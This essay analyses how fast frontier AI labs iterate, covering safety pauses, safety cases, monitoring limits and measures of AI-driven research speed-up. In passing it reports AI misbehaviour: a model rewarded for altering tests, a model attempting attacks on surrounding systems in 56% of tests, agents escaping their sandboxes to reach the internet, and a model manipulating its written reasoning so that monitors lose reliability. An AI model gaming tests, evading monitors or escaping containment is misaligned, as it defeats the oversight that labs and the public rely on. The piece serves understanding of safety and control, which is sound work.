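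The starting point was also unusual, because Astra's allocation had already fallen before 7 August, and most of the GPU time in Astra-class RL experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to runs testing the new safety and security measures. Some of the later fall may therefore reflect the end of those tests rather than research that the restrictions prevented. The figures cover one week and only the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed.

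The July shutdown affected every model because training on all of them used the container service. RL compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. A lab can work around a restriction on one model by using another, but a flaw in a system that all its models share can stop most of the work at once.

### Anthropic's delays

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be going in different directions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not think it needed to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August, in a post on improving its alignment and security, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. A lab can keep training on its other environments during such a pause, so the pause mainly delays the skills that the paused environments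 teach.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run delays its next base model, and would lengthen a six-month cycle between base models by 23%. Post-training on existing models can continue in the meantime, and if Anthropic's chips are as easy to reassign as OpenAI's were, researchers can use the ones reserved for pretraining. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he calls six weeks very substantial when leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

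Moving staff may slow research more than the wait does. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Rojas (2026) says in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that they come from the teams that work on RL, pretraining and inference. OpenAI's restricted chips went to other research on its models, but Anthropic's staff have left the teams that advance the frontier. If Lambert is right that a small core group makes the important decisions about a model, losing a few senior people from that group could matter more than losing many others.

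Before including a significant algorithmic advance in training, Anthropic now also assesses whether the advance is safe and whether staff will still be able to monitor the resulting model. For example, a method that made a model better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning might raise scores but leave monitors with less to read. Staff can do much of this assessment while the lab tests the change at larger scale, so that it adds no time. If they start only after the change has passed those tests, the assessment delays every major advance.

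### Safety cases before training runs

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. In aviation or nuclear power, the case concerns a system that engineers have already designed. Making a safety case for training is harder because the model's abilities and behaviour change during the run.

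On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually be as rigorous as real safety cases, but admits that this will be hard because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes the procedure in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. The document has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, staff and automated tools review the training data, and agents find and repair RL environments with flawed scoring. The reviewers also check whether the model notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. A member of another team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has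 to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

How much the proposal slows a lab depends on when the team starts writing. Suppose preparing a large RL run takes ten days, while the safety case takes eight days to write, the dissent report three more, and the answer and the leaders' review another three. The run starts four days late if the team begins writing on the first day of preparation, but on time if it begins four days before that. The small experiments that make up most of a lab's research would not need a safety case, because the proposal concerns frontier runs.

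A lab can't plan for a veto, or for a discovery that undermines a safety case. Under the guidelines, staff who find a new security flaw that could invalidate a safety case have to start a plan for pausing every run it affects. The lab would then stop several runs at once, as OpenAI did in July, and the researchers who needed their results would all have to wait for the same repair.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. In November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It says its new requirements slow model releases but gives no figure for the effect on research. The blogger behind thezvi doubts the guidelines would be enough but thinks following them fully would be a vast improvement.

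### Safety work that also improves the model

Some safety work would be worth doing even if a lab cared only about how useful its models were. A coding model rewarded for passing tests by altering them hasn't learned to write better code, and the compute used to train it that way was wasted. OpenAI says it now applies alignment techniques to more of the training process, including better scoring of attempts and training models to be honest about their actions. Both also help researchers who have to trust an agent's report of an experiment. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Altman said the model would not have been good for users.

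OpenAI's tests of Astra show that a model can become safer and more capable at once. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which agents had attacked Hugging Face, and tested whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests. OpenAI reports that Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. The test doesn't show that better alignment caused the gain in ability, since Astra differs from Sol in many other ways.

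Other safety work makes a model less useful. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks, and its monitoring of customers resembles its internal monitoring. Agents save researchers the most time on long-running tasks, so false alarms there would reduce the benefit of AI help.

Estimates of how fast a lab can iterate should count only some safety work as lost time. Repairing a faulty scorer counts as data work, because a lab would have to do it anyway. Moving workloads to a more secure cluster does little to improve the next model's abilities, and it counts as delay for as long as it holds up an experiment.

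### Whether AI can speed up safety work

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts safety and security research as part of AI research and development, but suggests that AI may speed it up less than capabilities research. Progress in safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour.

If AI sped up other work more than safety work, safety work would take up a growing share of the cycle, as Amdahl's law implies. Suppose two days of a 20-day cycle are safety work that other steps wait for. If AI makes the other 18 days of work four times as fast but safety work only 1.25 times as fast, the cycle falls to 6.1 days. Safety work then takes up 26% of the cycle instead of 10%, and the whole cycle is 3.3 times as fast, instead of the four times it would be if safety work had sped up equally.

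Evidence from 2026 suggests that security work may be an exception. An attempt to escape from a sandbox either succeeds or fails, so agents can search for flaws and check each repair. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Claude is helping it write replacements for outside software. OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models. In September, OpenAI's agents found flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet, and the company finished the repairs and restarted training within 11 days.

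There is no comparable test for whether a model is aligned, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Monitors depend heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says this is becoming less reliable. Astra can manipulate its written reasoning, and some models can finish complex tasks without writing any. He expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He also thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to build defences, so he sees risk in slowing down too.

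In November, he proposed making this a rule. Labs would agree on a limit on how capable their models may become, and exceed it only after reaching a specified monitoring milestone. One measure of capability would be log-perplexity, which shows how well a base model predicts the next token in a fixed set of text, where lower scores are better. On OpenAI's company code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

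OpenAI has a commercial reason to want a shared limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it argued for common standards. A lab that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, but a common limit would make them all wait for the same milestone.

For a lab at such a limit, faster coding and more chips would bring the next base model forward only if they helped the lab reach the monitoring milestone. But Hindustan Times points out that labs use different training data and divide text into tokens differently, so their log-perplexity scores may be hard to compare. Log-perplexity may also miss gains from post-training. Unless the other agreed measures captured those gains, a lab waiting at the limit could keep improving its models through RL.

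## Putting the parts together: how much faster labs are moving

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduces the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of all the company's AI research and development Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic plans to publish the measure regularly.

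### What the index counts

The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means AL4, where a person only supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. At AL3, people still direct Claude closely.

Epoch AI had relied on its writers' own judgement. Anthropic started from records of its staff's work, such as Slack messages and other internal documents, and used its own models to rate that work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists.

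Written records can mislead any rater. If a researcher talks an agent out of several bad ideas and then posts only the result, the work looks as though Claude led it. Agents may also finish jobs that nobody writes about. If these errors stayed constant over time, they would distort the index's level more than its rise. But staff who delegate more may write less about their own part, in which case the error would grow with the index.

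The agents' share of the work also can't show whether people are doing less. Suppose Anthropic's staff used to do 100 units of work. If agents have taken over 26 of those, the staff have 74 left. If the staff still do all 100 and agents lead another 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted, the agents' share is also 26%, but nobody's time has been freed. Claude's 800 fixes for API errors were additional work of this kind.

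### From a share to a speed-up

The simplest calculation treats the 26% as a share of the iteration cycle and assumes that it now takes no time. If nothing else changed, Amdahl's law gives 1 / 0.74, or 1.35 times the old speed. This overstates the gain from AL4 work, since someone has to supervise it. It also leaves out any gain from AL3 work, where AI does less but which the table treats as 64% of the cycle. The table treats everything below AL3 as the remaining 10%.

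| AL4 work (26%) | AL3 work (64%) | Other work (10%) | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times faster | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1.26 times faster |
| Takes no time | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1.35 |
| 5 times faster | 1.5 times faster | Unchanged | 1.73 |
| 5 times faster | 1.84 times faster | Unchanged | 2.00 |
| Takes no time | 1.6 times faster | Unchanged | 2.00 |
| 5 times faster | 3 times faster | Unchanged | 2.74 |

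If Claude-led work were the only work to speed up, doubling the lab's speed would require Claude to lead half of the lab's work and finish it instantly, or to lead 62.5% of it at five times the old speed. If the work that people and Claude do together (AL3) also sped up, 26% would be enough. The speed of this shared work therefore matters more at present than the headline figure.

Work is only part of the cycle, though. In the earlier example of a 22-day cycle, the run took ten days and the queue for chips took one. Suppose agents cut coding from five days to one and analysis from two to one, AI reviewers halve the four days of review, and closer monitoring saves one day of the run by catching failures early. The cycle falls to 14 days, so S is 1.57. For M = V × S to reach 2, each cycle would also have to bring 27% more progress. Otherwise, the run would have to shrink further, from nine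 days to six.

Pauses reduce the speedup. Restrictions that stopped the main work for a tenth of the year would lower it from 1.57 to about 1.41. The pauses of 2026 belong in this calculation because the labs imposed them in response to what their models could do, and a lab without such models would not have needed them. Routine monitoring seems to take much less time. Anthropic checks every action its agents take before it happens, usually within seconds.

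### What staff report

Researchers' own estimates are far higher than anything in the table. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. By October, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated around 12 times in informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regards the October answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

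METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in more detail in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The survey asked 16 employees how likely it was that Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Employees read in the introduction that their answers would help decide whether to rule the capability out. Five employees initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of the five never answered the question directly.

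These faults could have made the model look weaker than it was, whereas staff who enjoy a new tool may overrate how much it helps them. METR's broader objection applies to both kinds of survey. Running randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their own work. Surveying 130 people instead of 16 reduces noise but wouldn't correct a bias that most of them shared.

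Estimates also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI tools had made them three times as fast, at the median, but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value because people give AI many tasks that were barely worth doing. Respondents estimated that AI tools multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected the figure to reach 2.5 in March 2027.

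Even an accurate figure for how much faster staff work would have to be converted into a figure for research progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress through staff productivity would take an uplift about ten times larger than it had observed, which would be 40-fold if it had observed a fourfold uplift. Redwood Research doubts this and guesses that about a fivefold uplift would be enough, if uplift means that everyone works that much faster. It understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply that an uplift of around eightfold would be needed.

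If progress rises as a fixed power of staff speed, that power is 0.19 (ln 2 / ln 40) on Anthropic's estimate and 0.43 on Redwood's.

| Staff speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Progress if staff are 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 40 times (Anthropic, for a fourfold uplift) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project's model) | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
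| 5 times (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |

The progress multiplier depends as much on the conversion as on the poll. A reader who trusts the 12 and one who trusts the 4 could both arrive at 1.6 if they used different conversions.

OpenAI instead asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. A team that would give up 40% of its people values the agents about as much as having two-thirds more staff, a factor of about 1.7, which is far less than 12.

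The compute answer gives a rough estimate of how much the agents speed up a team. If progress were proportional to compute, losing 30% would slow a team by a factor of 1.43, so the agents would be speeding it up by that factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a frontier researcher with a tenth of the compute would work at 0.4 times the present speed, which implies that the same loss would slow the team by a factor of only about 1.15. These choices are hypothetical, but the question has an advantage over a productivity poll because it makes people compare the agents with something else they want.

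### The doubling-of-pace test

Anthropic has set a threshold for the speed-up at which it plans to have stronger protections in place against theft of its models and better monitoring of its AI development. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

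To look for signs of this, Anthropic combines each model's benchmark scores into one number, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then compares how fast these combined scores rise in recent and earlier periods. If they used to rise 10 points a year and now rise 19, they are rising 1.9 times as fast.

Estimates of how much faster labs are moving depend on where the recent period begins and which models it includes. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's estimates ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic attributed that jump to human research. It had reason to wait for a sustained rise, because one strong model can greatly steepen a trend line fitted over a short period. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not believe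 the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic also invited METR to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, until 29 October, with access to internal benchmark scores, training data on compute and efficiency, and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The benchmark index alone gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

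Unreleased models explain part of the change since August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, compares the estimates in Anthropic's documents, which were at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models, three of which finished training between July and October. From the public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

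METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess, which is very uncertain, is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. The progress multiplier is therefore 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, rather than 2. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.1. The old pace already included some AI help, though. If that help made the old pace 10% faster, the central figure rises to about 1.8.

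It is therefore debatable whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the report shows that it has. The combined pace supports her, but METR's central guess for the part caused by AI is slightly below the threshold. Neither reading is certain, because the full range extends from well below the threshold to well above it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said the company would publish its own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

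The public has to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation for its access. Even so, METR criticised the company, saying that its August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

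METR notes that its estimate could be too high because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, which AI systems improve at fastest, and because Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, making its recent growth look more impressive. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further recently and the index has sometimes understated gains in practical work.

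### Why the numbers disagree

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Output per person, Anthropic staff's estimate, October 2026 | 12 times |
| Merged code per Anthropic engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Output per person, Anthropic staff's estimate, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Speed of work, METR's survey | 3 times |
| Pace of benchmark gains at Anthropic, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times |
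| Part of that gain due to AI, from METR's 80% | About 1.7 times |
| Value of work, METR's survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Cycle speed if Claude-led work took no time | 1.35 times |

These figures come from different groups and dates, but they would differ even for one researcher in one week. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else, and agents now make coding 10 times faster. The same work takes 22 hours instead of 40, so the researcher is 1.8 times as fast overall.

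If the researcher spends the 18 saved hours on more coding, they produce extra code that would once have taken 180 hours. Their code output is now 10 times what it was, and the week's work would have taken 220 hours without AI, so they can truthfully report being 5.5 times as productive. But most of the extra code is work the researcher didn't think worth doing before. If the extra code is worth as much as the coding they used to do in a week, the total value of the week's work is only 1.5 times what it was.

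The next loss comes in turning a person's extra output into more experiments, because writing more code doesn't give the lab more chips to run them on. Even if the lab can run more experiments, the best 20 ideas in a queue of 100 are probably worth more than the next 20, so doubling the number of experiments usually produces less than twice the progress.

For the same reason, a lab can't estimate its speedup by applying a standard discount to a poll or a count of code. The right discount depends on how much of the extra work was worth doing and how scarce chips were, and both change from month to month.

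### How evenly the speed-up spreads

OpenAI's latest figures partly answer Newman's question about which parts of the work AI would leave behind. From March to October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam had read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Either success has risen since then, or the newer data show a rise that the earlier data did not.

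The averages hide large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing inference code.

Suppose a project spends equal time on these three activities, and an agent's success saves all the time a task would have taken while a failure saves none. Monitoring then goes 4.8 times as fast, launching 1.5 times and inference code 1.3 times. The whole project goes only 1.9 times as fast, less than the 2.5 average of the three speed-ups, because launching and inference code now take up most of the time. If agents could monitor every run without help, a gain of 21 percentage points, the project would still go only 2.1 times as fast as it did originally. Raising the success rate on inference code by the same amount, from 25% to 46%, would have the same effect.

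The calculation overstates the agents' benefit, since someone has to find each failure and may lose time fixing it. It also shows why anyone estimating the speedup should look first at the tasks with the lowest success rates. A lab can report a large gain in monitoring that hardly shortens its iteration cycle.

The speed-up is also uneven across people. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent inference a day at API prices, four times the mid-August figure, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A project with several contributors may still have to wait for those who use agents least, particularly if agents do their kind of work badly.

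### Whether the acceleration continues

A lab that has doubled its pace may hold the new pace or keep accelerating, and the evidence from Anthropic doesn't clearly distinguish the two. Rodriguez says the line of Anthropic's benchmark scores suddenly became about twice as steep around October 2025. A single change like that would mean that AI help raised research to a faster but constant pace. If the pace has instead risen steadily all year from the old one, and averaged 1.9 times the old one, it has now reached about 2.8 times, near the top of METR's range.

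METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. It says it isn't confident in this conclusion and that its view of the limits changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of the limits from the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether they were far away or METR had too little time to find them.

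Extrapolations of the R&D Automation Index vary widely. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August would reach 50% in February 2027 and 90% around the end of 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, the usual shape for the spread of a new technology, would have reached 50% in October 2026 and would reach 90% in February 2027.

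METR's findings from October fit the slower path better. Staff told METR that AI mostly sped up their work by assisting them, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The last part of the index may also be the hardest to automate, because it includes deciding what to pursue and whether to believe a result. Even if the index reached 90%, the remaining tenth would limit the cycle to ten times its old speed.

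### What to measure

The R&D Automation Index would be more useful for estimating how much faster labs are moving if Anthropic weighted it by time on the critical path. An AI that leads 26% of the work could be leading many small jobs that nothing waits for, or a few that hold up everything else. Publishing the index separately for each activity, as OpenAI has begun to do with success rates, would show which activities lag. Having people rate a sample of the same records would show how far Claude's ratings can be trusted.

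A lab could also record when each change passes from one step to the next. The median time from proposing a change to including it in the main model is close to what we need to estimate the iteration cycle, and it isn't inflated just because agents write more code. It should be measured separately for pretraining and post-training, since long waits for the next base model would otherwise obscure how quickly other changes move. Lowering standards would also shorten this time, so the lab needs to track quality too, such as by the share of changes that engineers later remove.

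In its review of the February risk report, METR recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on each input to research, because these may reveal acceleration earlier. If the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability used to fall by half each year and now falls by three quarters, research has sped up, even if no new model is public. Efficiency on a fixed task stops being informative once the task is trivial, so the lab has to keep adding harder tasks.

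The split between pay and compute in a research budget is also useful. Spending should shift towards compute when agents take over work that people did, though falling chip prices can cause the same shift. Researchers' hours provide a check. If their time shifts from code to review, the limit has moved to review, whatever they believe about their own productivity.

Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute and about 12% of the compute behind AI-led research. One week may be unrepresentative, but regular figures would show how much compute each new model leaves for experiments. They should also include counts of incidents in which agents get around their controls, because such incidents stopped more of OpenAI's training in 2026 than any shortage of code.
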